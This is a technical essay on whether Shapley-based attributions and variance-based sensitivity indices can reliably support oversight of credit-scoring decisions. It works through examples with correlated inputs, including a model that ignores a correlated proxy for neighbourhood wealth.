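# Whether Shapley attributions are identifiable enough to support oversight of model decisions

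## Shapley attributions, sensitivity analysis and what it means to be identifiable

A Shapley attribution divides a predictive model's output among its input features, giving each feature a number for its contribution. These numbers add up to the whole output. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to share a team's earnings among its members. Machine-learning practitioners now use it widely to explain single decisions, mostly through SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods introduced in 2017.

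Consumer credit is a typical setting. When a lender refuses a loan because its model predicts too high a risk of default, it must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. Lenders increasingly use Shapley values to find those reasons, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide from an American research organisation, and only the top four or five typically appear on the notice. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes one lending company's procedure. Upstart computes a SHAP value for every feature, adds up the values of features that represent similar concepts, and ranks the groups by how much they hurt the application. An applicant with many recent credit inquiries may then read that those inquiries counted against the loan.

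An overseer, whether a regulator, an auditor or the applicant, may want to learn from such a notice which inputs the model uses. For example, an applicant who never had a student loan but sees a student loan default among the reasons can have the record corrected. The overseer may also want to know whether a protected trait such as race or sex influences outcomes, perhaps through a proxy (a feature correlated with the trait), and what would change the decision. FinRegLab lists similar purposes for refusal notices, which should help people find errors, discourage discrimination and show applicants how to improve their standing. A list of the largest SHAP values can serve these purposes only if the values are well determined and measure the right thing.

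### Dividing a total

The Shapley rule needs a value function, written v, that gives every set of features a worth. The empty set is worth nothing. In the loan case, v(u) might be the score that the model would be expected to give on the features in the set u alone, minus its average score. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature j is

φj = Σ [ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(u ∪ {j}) − v(u) ]

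The sum runs over every set u that excludes j, and s is the number of features in u. The right-hand bracket is the worth that j adds when it joins u. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which the features before j are exactly those in u. The Shapley value of j is therefore the average worth it adds over all orderings of the features.

For example, an applicant might score 60 points below average in a model with two features, debt and missed payments. Debt alone contributes −20 points, missed payments alone −30, and the two together −60. Debt adds −20 if it comes first and −60 − (−30) = −30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −25. Missed payments add −30 if they come first and −40 if they come second, so their value is −35. The two values add up to −60, and each includes half of the −10 points that appear only when both features are present.

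The case for this rule over others rests on axioms. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, state four:

- Efficiency: the values of all the features add up to the worth of the full set.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same worth to every set containing neither of them receive the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
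- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) retells the proof, which starts from simple games where a set of features is worth some amount c if it contains every member of a given team, and nothing otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to every feature outside the team, and symmetry and efficiency then force an equal split of c among the members. Every value function is a sum of such games, one for each possible team, so additivity determines its attributions too.

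The theorem takes v as given. Suppose the lender computes the worth of a set by a different rule, under which a high debt also raises the expected number of missed payments because the two are correlated in past data. Debt alone might now be worth −50 and missed payments alone −40, with the pair still at −60. The Shapley values become −35 for debt and −25 for missed payments. This reverses the order of the reasons on the notice, although the applicant and the model are unchanged and both divisions satisfy all four axioms.

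Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, states its uniqueness theorem for a given mapping from "present" and "absent" features to inputs that the model can process. Sundararajan and Najmi's *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) surveys the mappings in use and concludes that their variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That goes a little far, since the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing a fixed value function v among the features. But it doesn't help in choosing v, which Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), describes as often the most consequential modelling decision in Shapley-based work. The main candidates are conditional attribution, which fills in missing features from their distribution given the known ones, and marginal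 attribution, which fills them in from background data regardless of the known ones. The two agree in general only when the features are independent.

Analysts must also choose the background data. By default, many SHAP programs compare the applicant with a random sample from the data used to develop the model. FinRegLab reports that many lenders override this and compare the applicant with people whose loans they approved, reasoning that the notice should explain a refusal. Other lenders use everyone who applied. Each comparison group defines a different quantity with its own unique Shapley values.

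### One decision or the spread of all decisions

SHAP divides a single prediction. Its values can be positive or negative, and they add up to the gap between one applicant's score and the average. A different use of the same rule divides the variance of the output across everyone the model might score. Writing Y = f(X) for the output, the worth of a set u is then

v(u) = Var(E[Y | Xu])

which is the variance of the expected output given the features in u. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, gave the resulting values the name Shapley effects. Knowing more features never explains less variance, so Shapley effects cannot be negative. After division by Var(Y) they add up to one.

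Attributions for a whole population and for a single decision can rank features differently. Income may account for most of the spread in scores across a lender's market, while one applicant with an average income is refused mainly because of missed payments. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) gives an insurance example, in which the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most for the portfolio. The paper also shows how the two levels are connected. Each person has a squared difference between the expected output given their known features and the overall average output. The mean of this square over all people is the variance explained by the known features, which is the quantity used to compute Shapley effects. By additivity, a Shapley effect is therefore the average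 of individual Shapley values that divide the squared difference. Averaging ordinary SHAP values, or their absolute values, gives a different quantity.

An overseer who asks why a particular person did not get a loan is asking about one prediction. If the overseer suspects that a lender's model treats a whole group worse, the concern is the spread of outcomes, so *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) proposes variance shares for analysing the fairness of a decision function.

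### Sensitivity analysis with independent inputs

Shapley effects belong to global sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs produces uncertainty in its output. The field developed around computer models of physical systems, such as a plane's wing or a flooding river. These models are often slow code with no readable formula, so an analyst studying one is in much the same position as an auditor examining a credit model.

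The basic quantity is the one already used as a value function. Hold Xj at some value, average the output over the other inputs, and record how far that average moves as Xj varies. The first-order Sobol' index is the size of this movement as a share of the output variance:

Sj = Var(E[Y | Xj]) / Var(Y)

The total Sobol' index works from the other side. It is the share of variance still unexplained when every input except Xj is known:

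Tj = E[Var(Y | X−j)] / Var(Y)

where X−j stands for all the inputs but Xj. The names honour the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol'. In a lecture introducing the indices, Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, gives a practical reading for independent inputs. An input with a large first-order index is important. An input with a small total index is unimportant, and an analyst can freeze it at a fixed value without losing much; even an adversary in control of that input could do little to the output.

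The gap between the two indices comes from interactions, and a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 makes them visible. It writes any model with finite variance as a sum of pieces:

f(X) = f0 + Σ fj(Xj) + Σ fjk(Xj, Xk) + …

Here f0 is the mean output. The term fj is the output averaged over all inputs except Xj, minus f0. The term fjk is the output averaged over all inputs except Xj and Xk, minus f0, fj and fk. Terms for larger sets are defined in the same way. When the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated with each other, so the variance of the output is the sum of their variances.

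An example is f(X) = X1 + X1·X2, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of f is zero. The piece for X1 is X1, with variance 1. The piece for X2 is zero because its effect averages to zero over X1. The interaction X1·X2 has variance 1. The output variance is therefore 2, and the shares are as follows.

| Input | First-order Sobol' index | Shapley effect | Total Sobol' index |
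|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| X2 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Sum | 50% | 100% | 150% |

The first-order indices leave the interaction out, the total indices count it twice, and Shapley effects count it once, split evenly between the two inputs. The split is even because Shapley effects average over all the orders in which the inputs can be introduced. In each order, the interaction is credited to the later of the two inputs, and each input is the later one in half of the orders. An interaction among three inputs is credited to the last of the three, and each is last in a third of the orders. In general, if σ²u is the variance of the piece that belongs to the set u, the unnormalised Shapley effect of input j is the sum of σ²u divided by the number of members of u, over all sets u that contain j.

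When the inputs are independent, the Shapley effect of input j lies between its first-order and total Sobol' indices, as Owen and Prieur point out. The first-order index counts only the variance due to j alone. The total index adds all of every interaction involving j, while the Shapley effect adds only a fraction of each. The Sobol' indices take much less computation, so if the two are close together, an analyst can know the Shapley effect well without calculating it.

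Each Sobol' index also corresponds to a practical question. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists several such questions, including which input an analyst should pin down first to reduce the output's uncertainty most, and which inputs can be fixed without losing information. For independent inputs, the first-order and total indices address these two questions directly, respectively. Shapley effects have the advantage of adding up to the total output variance, but the 25% that X2 receives in the table doesn't address either question. It is the mean of two figures: learning X2 on its own removes none of the output variance on average, and learning it after X1 removes half. An overseer who reads the 25% as the amount of variance that X2 "causes" would be wrong in both cases.

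Much of this depends on the inputs being independent. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) repeats the standard warning that Hoeffding's decomposition is no longer unique when the inputs are dependent, and Iooss and Prieur show that the bracketing can then fail. Credit data contain many correlated features. Income is correlated with age and debt, and both income and debt are correlated with where people live.

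### When a quantity is identifiable

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available information determines it uniquely. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability broadly enough to cover explanations. One function maps each state of the world under consideration to what the analyst can observe, and another maps it to the estimand, the quantity the analyst wants to learn. The estimand is identifiable at a given observation if it has the same value in every state that produces that observation. If its value differs between those states, the analyst can at best report the set of values consistent with the observation, which Basse and Bojinov call the identification region.

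For example, suppose a regression has two predictors, X1 and X2, that always equal each other and the output. Coefficients of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half and a half all fit the data perfectly, so the prediction is identifiable but the coefficients are not. A larger sample doesn't help, because X1 and X2 are equal in every new row too. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, wanted statisticians to distinguish this kind of limit from finite-sample error.

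The same split between prediction and explanation can occur in any model of people. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that a model's forecast can be identifiable while its explanation is not, even when the computation is fully transparent. In their example from epidemiology, the same count of recorded cases fits either many infections of which doctors detect few, or few infections of which they detect most. Collecting more counts of the same kind cannot show which account is right, and each may call for a different policy. A comparable problem arises in research on the internal workings of neural networks. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable when it is the only valid one under fixed standards. In small trained networks, they found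 many incompatible accounts of the computation that all passed strict causal tests.

People who call a Shapley attribution "unreliable" may have quite different faults in mind, so it helps to ask about each fault separately.

A Shapley attribution is uniquely defined once the model, the value function, the comparison group and the distribution of the inputs are fixed. If the lender says only that it "uses SHAP", several attributions are still possible.

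Recovery concerns whether an overseer can obtain that value with the data and model access they have. A lender can run its own code on any input. A regulator may have only a table of past applications and scores, and an applicant has only a single letter. Computation is another obstacle. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets of features, and some credit models use thousands of features, so software often samples the orderings and returns an estimate. A well-defined value can therefore be impossible to obtain, or its estimate can vary between runs.

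Even a Shapley value that is known exactly may not answer the overseer's question. In a later lecture, *Variable importance and explainable AI*, Owen (2022) separates three senses of variable importance: the variable affects the real outcome causally, it affects the model's output mechanically, or leaving it out makes the predictions worse. An explanation of a prediction concerns the mechanical sense. A finding about discrimination or an applicant's prospects may need one of the other two.

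Owen adds that explaining a decision is hard even for someone who can compute the model's output at every possible input, because it means finding the causes of an effect. A trial can test whether a drug raises the risk of diabetes, but Owen follows a long line of writers in holding that experiments do not show whether the drug gave a particular patient diabetes. Similarly, a lender can test whether a smaller debt would have lifted an applicant above the cut-off. But when several features together kept the score down, how much of the refusal was "due to" the debt depends on a convention for sharing responsibility, such as the Shapley rule.

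These questions roughly match a list of faults in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper distinguishes estimation error, explanations that fit the system badly, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim based on it. Standard statistical practice deals with estimation error through larger samples and reported uncertainty, but these don't help when the claim is about something other than the quantity being estimated.

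An attribution can still be useful when it is not identified. Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when the evidence supports only a range of values, a regulator should ask whether the proposed action is justified throughout the range. If every defensible value function puts missed payments among an applicant's top four reasons, the exact number matters little for the notice. But if missed payments rank first under one value function and drop off the list under another, the notice reflects the lender's choice of method as much as the applicant's record.

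### A model that ignores one of its inputs

The smallest model in which these questions come apart has two inputs. Let X1 and X2 each follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. The model is

f(X) = X1

so it never reads X2. Owen and Prieur use this case to show how dependence enters a Shapley effect. In lending terms, X1 could be a score built from repayment history and X2 the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood, which in turn may be a proxy for race.

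When ρ = 0, Hoeffding's decomposition has a single term, X1, and the Sobol' indices and the Shapley effect all equal 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. When ρ is not 0, X2 alone helps predict the output, because the expected value of f(X) given X2 is ρ·X2. The set containing only X2 therefore has positive value under the variance value function. The dummy axiom no longer applies to X2, because it covers only features that add nothing to v, and a feature absent from the model's formula can still add to v.

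The overseer's original questions have clear answers here, regardless of what an attribution method returns. The model does not use X2, but its scores differ between rich and poor neighbourhoods, and the difference grows with ρ. Changing X2 in the application while leaving X1 alone would not change the score. We can't determine from the formula whether actually moving to another neighbourhood would eventually change someone's repayment history, because that is a causal question. A Shapley method returns one number for X2, and which of these facts that number reflects, if any, depends on the value function.

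The auditor's access to the model also matters. An auditor who can read the formula can see that X2 is missing from it, but one who has only a table of applicants and scores must infer this from the data, which gets harder as the correlation rises. At ρ = 1 the two inputs are equal for every applicant, so the auditor could not distinguish f(X) = X1 from f(X) = X2 however many applicants the table included.

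## Sharing out variance when inputs are correlated

When inputs are independent, the variances of the terms in Hoeffding's decomposition add up to the variance of the output. Since the 1990s, statisticians have looked for a way to divide the variance among correlated inputs. One approach modifies the decomposition to allow for correlation. Another skips decomposing the model and applies the Shapley rule to the variance that each set of inputs explains. Both approaches now have uniqueness results, but they can assign different shares of the variance to an input that the model ignores.

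### What correlation does to Hoeffding's terms

When the inputs are correlated, an analyst can still follow Hoeffding's recipe, subtracting the terms for smaller sets from the expected output given each set. Mara (2025) points out in *Hoeffding HDMR, Sobol’ HDMR and the Shapley Value* that this still produces a single answer. But the terms are now correlated with each other, and the usual warning that the decomposition is "no longer unique" refers to this correlation. The recipe and the requirement of uncorrelated terms lead to the same decomposition when the inputs are independent, but to different ones when they are dependent.

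Owen and Prieur demonstrate the problem on a linear model, f(X) = β1·X1 + β2·X2, where both inputs are standard Gaussian with correlation ρ. The expected value of X2 given X1 is ρ·X1, and vice versa, so the recipe gives

f1 = (β1 + β2ρ)·X1

f2 = (β2 + β1ρ)·X2

f12 = −β2ρ·X1 − β1ρ·X2

The term f1 includes the part of X2 that X1 predicts, and f2 includes the part of X1 that X2 predicts. Each shared part is therefore counted twice, and f12 subtracts the excess, so there is an interaction term even though the model is a plain sum. If both coefficients are 1 and ρ = 0.5, the three terms have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75. These add up to 5.25, but the variance of the output is only 3.

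Setting β1 = 1 and β2 = 0 gives the model f(X) = X1, which does not depend on X2. Its terms are X1, ρ·X2 and −ρ·X2, so X2 still has a term of its own, along with an "interaction" that exactly cancels it. At ρ = 0.9, these two terms each have a variance of 0.81, while the output has a variance of 1.

### The Stone–Hooker decomposition

Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 relaxed the requirement that all terms be uncorrelated. They required only that each term be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs, a property called hierarchical orthogonality. The interaction f12 must be uncorrelated with any function of X1 alone or X2 alone, so it contains only what neither input can explain by itself. The terms f1 and f2 may be correlated with each other.

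For the linear model, the terms β1·X1 and β2·X2 satisfy this requirement with no interaction. For f(X) = X1, the term for X2 is zero. The repaired decomposition thus matches what someone would read from the formula.

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that such a decomposition exists and is unique if the inputs satisfy a condition on their joint density p. For some constant M greater than 0, and for every way of splitting the inputs into a set u and the rest,

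p(x) ≥ M · p(xu) · p(x−u)

Without M, the right-hand side is the density the inputs would have if the two groups were independent. Under this condition, dependence can therefore make a combination of inputs rarer than it would be under independence, but only by a bounded factor.

The importance of a set u then includes covariances as well as a variance:

Su = [ Var(fu) + Σ Cov(fu, fv) ] / Var(Y)

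The sum runs over the sets v that neither contain u nor lie inside it. These indices add up to one, and with independent inputs they reduce to the ordinary Sobol' indices.

Owen and Prieur object to this approach on two grounds, the first being how many distributions the density condition excludes. It rules out any distribution with a hole, meaning a combination that never occurs although each part of it does. Credit files are full of holes. For example, an applicant who has never borrowed cannot have a loan default. The condition also rules out correlated Gaussian inputs, which have no holes. Suppose ρ is positive and compare the joint density with the product of the separate densities at the point where X1 = x and X2 = −x. The ratio is

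exp(−ρx² / (1 − ρ)) / √(1 − ρ²)

which falls to zero as x grows, so no constant M works. With ρ = 0.9, an applicant one standard deviation above average on one input and one below on the other is already about 3,500 times rarer than under independence.

Their other objection is that importance can be negative. For example, f(X) = X1 + 3·X2 has an output variance of 1 + 9 − 3 = 7 when the inputs each have variance 1, their correlation is −0.5, and their joint distribution satisfies the density condition. The index of X1 is (1 − 1.5)/7, or about −7%, and the index of X2 is about 107%. An input that the model doesn't use would have an index of zero, so it would rank above X1, which the model does use.

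The negative number shows that X1's contribution offsets part of the variation that X2 produces, because X1 tends to be low when X2 is high. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) reports two figures for each set of inputs: a structural contribution, which is the variance of its term, and a correlative contribution, which is the sum of its term's covariances with other terms. For X1 these are 1 and −1.5. An auditor can interpret the two figures together, but ranking inputs by the sum of the two would mislead.

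### A unique decomposition under other conditions

Il Idrissi and colleagues also replaced the density condition with two others. One forbids exact functional dependence. Any quantity that can be computed both from the inputs in a set A and from those in a set B must be computable from the inputs that A and B share. In particular, no input may be an exact function of the others.

The other condition restricts the angles between functions of the inputs. Functions with finite variance can be treated as vectors, and the correlation between two functions with mean zero is the cosine of the angle between them. For each pair of sets of inputs A and B, Il Idrissi and colleagues take the highest correlation between a function of A and a function of B, after removing whatever depends only on the inputs A and B share. They put the negatives of these correlations in a matrix with ones on the diagonal,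 and name the matrix after the mathematician Ivan Feshchenko. The condition requires this matrix to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive.

When both conditions hold, the decomposition can be built in steps, starting with the constants. For each single input, it adds the functions of that input that are uncorrelated with the constants. For each pair, it adds the functions of the pair that are uncorrelated with everything already built from its members. It continues the same way for larger sets, up to the full set of inputs. By the theorem, every model with finite output variance can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one function from each of these collections.

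Oblique projections extract the terms. A conditional expectation given X1 is a perpendicular projection, which finds the function of X1 closest to the output. If functions of X1 and functions of X2 are not at right angles, this closest function also includes part of what belongs to X2. An oblique projection onto one collection of functions moves parallel to the other collections, so functions in those collections contribute nothing. For f(X) = X1, the perpendicular projection onto functions of X2 is ρ·X2, while the oblique projection is zero. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that conditional expectations reproduce their decomposition only when the inputs are independent.

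They also define a dependence effect, which is the variance of the gap between the two projections. At ρ = 0.9, the ignored input has a structural contribution of 0 and a dependence effect of 0.81. An overseer could use both figures, because the first shows that the model does not read the neighbourhood's wealth and the second shows that this wealth still predicts the scores.

With two standard Gaussian inputs, the angle condition is easy to check. No function of X1 has a higher correlation with a function of X2 than |ρ|, a classical property of the Gaussian distribution. The relevant block of the matrix is therefore

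[ 1, −|ρ| ; −|ρ|, 1 ]

with eigenvalues 1 − |ρ| and 1 + |ρ|. Both are positive exactly when |ρ| is below 1, which also rules out exact functional dependence. So the decomposition exists and is unique at every correlation short of a perfect one. Some distributions with holes pass too. If the only possible combinations of two yes/no inputs are (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), all equally likely, the correlation is −0.5 and both conditions hold.

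The angle condition becomes much stricter with more inputs. For three Gaussian inputs whose pairwise correlations are all 0.5, each row in the single-input block of the matrix contains a 1 and two entries of −0.5. Each row therefore sums to zero, so the matrix is not positive definite. With d inputs that share a common positive correlation, the condition requires that correlation to be below 1/(d − 1), or about 0.03 for 30 inputs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a unique decomposition may still exist when it fails, but this theorem does not guarantee one for a typical credit model.

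Uniqueness also depends on a convention. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that they chose perpendicular complements at each step of the construction, and that other complements would give different decompositions. Adopting hierarchical orthogonality is therefore a choice comparable to choosing a value function.

### Unique but unstable

A quantity can be unique and still be hard to pin down. The norm of a projection is the largest factor by which it can stretch a function. A perpendicular projection has norm 1 and never magnifies anything. In the Gaussian case, the oblique projection onto functions of X1 with mean zero has norm

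1 / √(1 − ρ²)

This is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99, so a small change in the scores can change the term for X1 by up to seven times as much.

For example, at ρ = 0.99, compare f(X) = X1 with g(X) = 0.30·X1 + 0.71·X2. Both models' scores have a standard deviation of about 1, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The X2 term is zero in f but is the larger of the two terms in g. If X2 were neighbourhood wealth, a regulator would want to know which model a lender was using, but the two would give most applicants nearly the same score.

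An auditor who fits a linear regression to a table of noisy scores faces the same obstacle. The sampling variance of a coefficient grows with the square of this norm, and that square is about 5 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99, the auditor would need roughly fifty times as many applicants to estimate the coefficients as precisely as with independent inputs. Someone who can run the model avoids the problem by changing X2 while holding X1 fixed.

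The repaired decomposition is also hard to compute. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that it has no closed form for general dependent inputs, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls its computation in practice "a difficult and open problem". There has been progress in special cases. Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm (2025) estimates the terms for models built from decision trees, which are common in lending.

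In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give an explicit formula for Hoeffding's decomposition, also called functional ANOVA, when inputs are categorical, such as whether an applicant rents or owns a home. With standard computing resources, they can solve for every interaction exactly up to about 10,000 combinations of categories, a limit that thirteen yes/no features nearly reach with 8,192. The decomposition is unique when every combination can occur. When some cannot, several decompositions fit the same model, and they favour those with simple, low-order terms. For continuous inputs, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) constructs explicit building blocks for the terms. The result assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded box where their density stays above a positive constant, which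 again excludes Gaussian inputs.

### The case for Shapley effects

In 2014, Owen proposed using the Shapley rule to divide variance among independent inputs, and in 2016 Song, Nelson and Staum advocated the same rule for dependent inputs. The rule requires only the variance that each set of inputs explains, not a decomposition of the model. This explained variance exists whenever the output has finite variance.

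Owen and Prieur based their case on this property. Shapley effects remain non-negative and add up to one even when the input distribution has holes, or when the inputs are correlated Gaussians or exact copies of each other. For the model f(X) = X1 + 3·X2 with Gaussian inputs and a correlation of −0.5, the Shapley effects are about 7% and 93%, whereas the covariance-based indices are −7% and 107%.

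Song and colleagues also found that the Shapley effects do not change if the value of u is the average variance that remains when all inputs outside u are known. An analyst thus need not choose between counting the variance that a set explains and counting the variance that it alone could remove. With two inputs, this gives a simple formula, whatever the model and the dependence:

Shapley effect of Xj = (Sj + Tj) / 2

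where Sj and Tj are the first-order and total Sobol' indices.

For a linear model with any number of Gaussian inputs, Owen and Prieur derived a closed form. If the covariance matrix has full rank, the unnormalised Shapley effect is

φj = (1/d) Σ [ 1 / C(d − 1, s) ] × Cov(Xj, R | Xu)² / Var(Xj | Xu)

The sum runs over every set u that excludes j. Here s is the size of u, C(d − 1, s) is the number of such sets of that size, and R is the part of the linear formula that involves inputs outside u. Each fraction is the extra output variance that Xj explains once the inputs in u are known. The covariance can be nonzero even when the coefficient of Xj is zero, because R contains other inputs that are correlated with Xj.

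Shapley effects also do not depend on the units or scales of the inputs. Replacing income by its logarithm leaves them unchanged, because either can be calculated from the other. Two inputs that determine each other exactly have equal effects. Owen and Prieur give the extreme case f(X) = 1,000,000·X1 + X2, where X1 is a million times X2. The two inputs have the same Shapley effect, even though the formula appears to depend almost entirely on X1. Owen and Prieur find this reasonable because the output can be calculated from either input alone.

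Mara connects these global shares to explanations of single predictions. If we fill in missing features from their distribution given the known ones, the unnormalised Shapley effect of an input is the covariance between that input's attribution and the model's output across the population.

### The ignored input

For f(X) = X1, the Shapley effects follow from four numbers. The empty set explains no variance, X1 alone explains all of it, X2 alone explains ρ², and the pair explains all of it. If X2 comes first, it adds ρ². If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley effect is therefore

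ρ² / 2

and that of X1 is 1 − ρ²/2. At ρ = 0.9, the ignored input receives 0.405 of the variance. Iooss and Prieur worked out the Sobol' indices for the same model. The first-order indices are 1 for X1 and ρ² for X2, while the total indices are 1 − ρ² and 0.

| Correlation | S1 | T1 | Shapley effect of X1 | S2 | T2 | Shapley effect of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
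| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.595 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.510 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.490 |

With independent inputs, an input's first-order index is never larger than its total index. Here it is larger whenever ρ is not zero, though each Sobol' index still has a clear meaning. At ρ = 0.9, knowing only the neighbourhood's wealth accounts for 81% of the variance in scores, but knowing it as well as the repayment history accounts for no additional variance. The Shapley effect of 40.5% is the average of these two figures.

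The total index of X2 comes closest to showing an overseer that the model does not use X2. Iooss and Prieur observe that when an input's total index is zero, the output can be written as a function of the other inputs alone. But the total index of X1 falls to 0.02 at ρ = 0.99 and reaches zero at ρ = 1, although X1 is the only input the model uses. Under strong correlation, a total index near zero means that an input is dispensable, but the model may still use it.

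Shapley effects can also mislead audits that compare markets. If a lender used the same formula in two regions, one where ρ is 0.5 and one where it is 0.9, the table gives X2 a share of 12.5% in the first and 40.5% in the second. An auditor who read these shares as the model's reliance on each input would conclude that the lender weighs neighbourhood wealth more heavily in the second region, when the formula gives it no weight in either.

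Some rules treat the ignored input differently. For example, proportional marginal effects (PME) also divide the whole variance but give nothing to an input the model does not need.

Shapley effects are far more stable than the oblique terms because they are computed from conditional expectations, which never magnify a change in the scores. At ρ = 0.99, the Shapley effect of X1 is 0.510 in the model f(X) = X1 and 0.496 in the model g(X) = 0.30·X1 + 0.71·X2. An auditor would get nearly the same result for both, even though f ignores X2 and g depends on it more than on X1. This stability is useful to someone who wants to know which inputs carry information about the scores, but it hides which inputs the formula uses.

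### When the Sobol' bounds fail

The two Sobol' indices bracket the Shapley effect when inputs are independent. In models with two inputs this remains true under dependence, apart from the reversed order, because the Shapley effect is the midpoint. Iooss and Prieur found a model with three inputs where it fails:

Y = X1 + X2·X3

All three inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 and X3 have correlation ρ, and X2 is independent of both. The output variance is 2, and the figures for X3 are

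S3 = ρ² / 2

T3 = (1 − ρ²) / 2

Shapley effect = 1/4 + ρ² / 12

The Shapley effect is at least as large as both Sobol' indices when ρ² is between 3/7 and 3/5, a correlation of roughly ±0.65 to ±0.77. At ρ² = 0.5, both Sobol' indices of X3 are 25%, while its Shapley effect is about 29%. The old bounds would have implied a Shapley effect of exactly 25%.

The excess comes from the orderings in which X3 is in the middle. The first-order index measures what X3 adds when it comes first, and the total index measures what it adds when it comes last. Both are 25% here. If X3 comes after X1 but before X2, it adds nothing, because it could only help to predict X1, which is already known, and the product still averages to zero without X2. If it comes after X2 but before X1, it adds 75%, because it both completes the product and helps to predict X1. X3 therefore adds 37.5% on average in the middle position,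 which neither Sobol' index reflects.

*Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* (Lamboni, 2026) restores the bounds on the Shapley effect with a different pair of indices. The method rewrites the correlated inputs as functions of independent variables, one ordering at a time. Each new variable represents what an input adds to those before it in the ordering. Computing Sobol' indices for these variables and averaging over the possible sets of earlier inputs gives each input a main index and a total index, and its Shapley effect always lies between the two. In a linear model with Gaussian inputs and a full-rank covariance matrix, all three are equal. The new indices take fewer model runs than a direct calculation over all orderings, but the bound on the number of runs still roughly doubles with each additional correlated input. An auditor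 of a model with hundreds of correlated features would need further shortcuts.

### The dispute over correlation

Iooss and Prieur write that Shapley effects "were recently introduced to overcome this problem", referring to the difficulty of interpreting Sobol' indices when inputs are dependent. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, dispute that the problem has been overcome. They accept that the Shapley rule distributes a shared contribution among correlated inputs, but doubt that this solves the difficulty. Their argument uses the model

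Y = β·X1 + γ·X2 + … + γ·Xd + noise

and asks how important X1 is in four cases. The inputs are either independent or identical to one another, each with variance 1, and either only X1 has a coefficient or only the others do. Verdinelli and Wasserman compare the Shapley value with LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), which is the loss in predictive accuracy when one feature is dropped and the prediction refitted.

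| Coefficients | Inputs | LOCO for X1 | Shapley value of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X1 (γ = 0) | Independent | β² | β² |
| Only X1 (γ = 0) | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| Only the others (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the others (β = 0) | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

LOCO and the Shapley value both work when the inputs are independent. When the inputs are identical and only X1 has a coefficient, X1's LOCO is zero because any copy can replace it, and its Shapley value shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. If instead only the other inputs have coefficients, X1 has a positive Shapley value even though it does not appear in the formula.

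The last entry in the table differs from the paper's formula, γ²d². With identical inputs, the predictable part of Y is γ(d − 1)·X1, so its variance is γ²(d − 1)². Because every input carries the same information, symmetry and efficiency require an equal split of this variance among all d inputs. With ten inputs and γ = 1, the variance is 81 and each input receives 8.1. The paper's formula would give X1 alone a value of 100, which is more than the total. The qualitative point still holds after the correction, since an input with no coefficient gets a positive value that grows with d.

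When all d inputs are identical, X1 receives 1/d of the explained variance. With ten inputs, that is 10% whether X1 is the only input in the formula or the only one missing from it. The Shapley effect therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and neither can LOCO, which is zero in both. No other measure computed from the data alone could do so either, because if β equals γ(d − 1), the two models predict the same outcome for every case that can occur. An equal split is therefore reasonable, since nothing in the data favours one copy over another.

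Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection is therefore stronger when the correlation is high but not perfect. At ρ = 0.9, the Shapley effect assigns 40.5% of the variance to X2, even though enough data can show that f(X) = X1 does not use X2.

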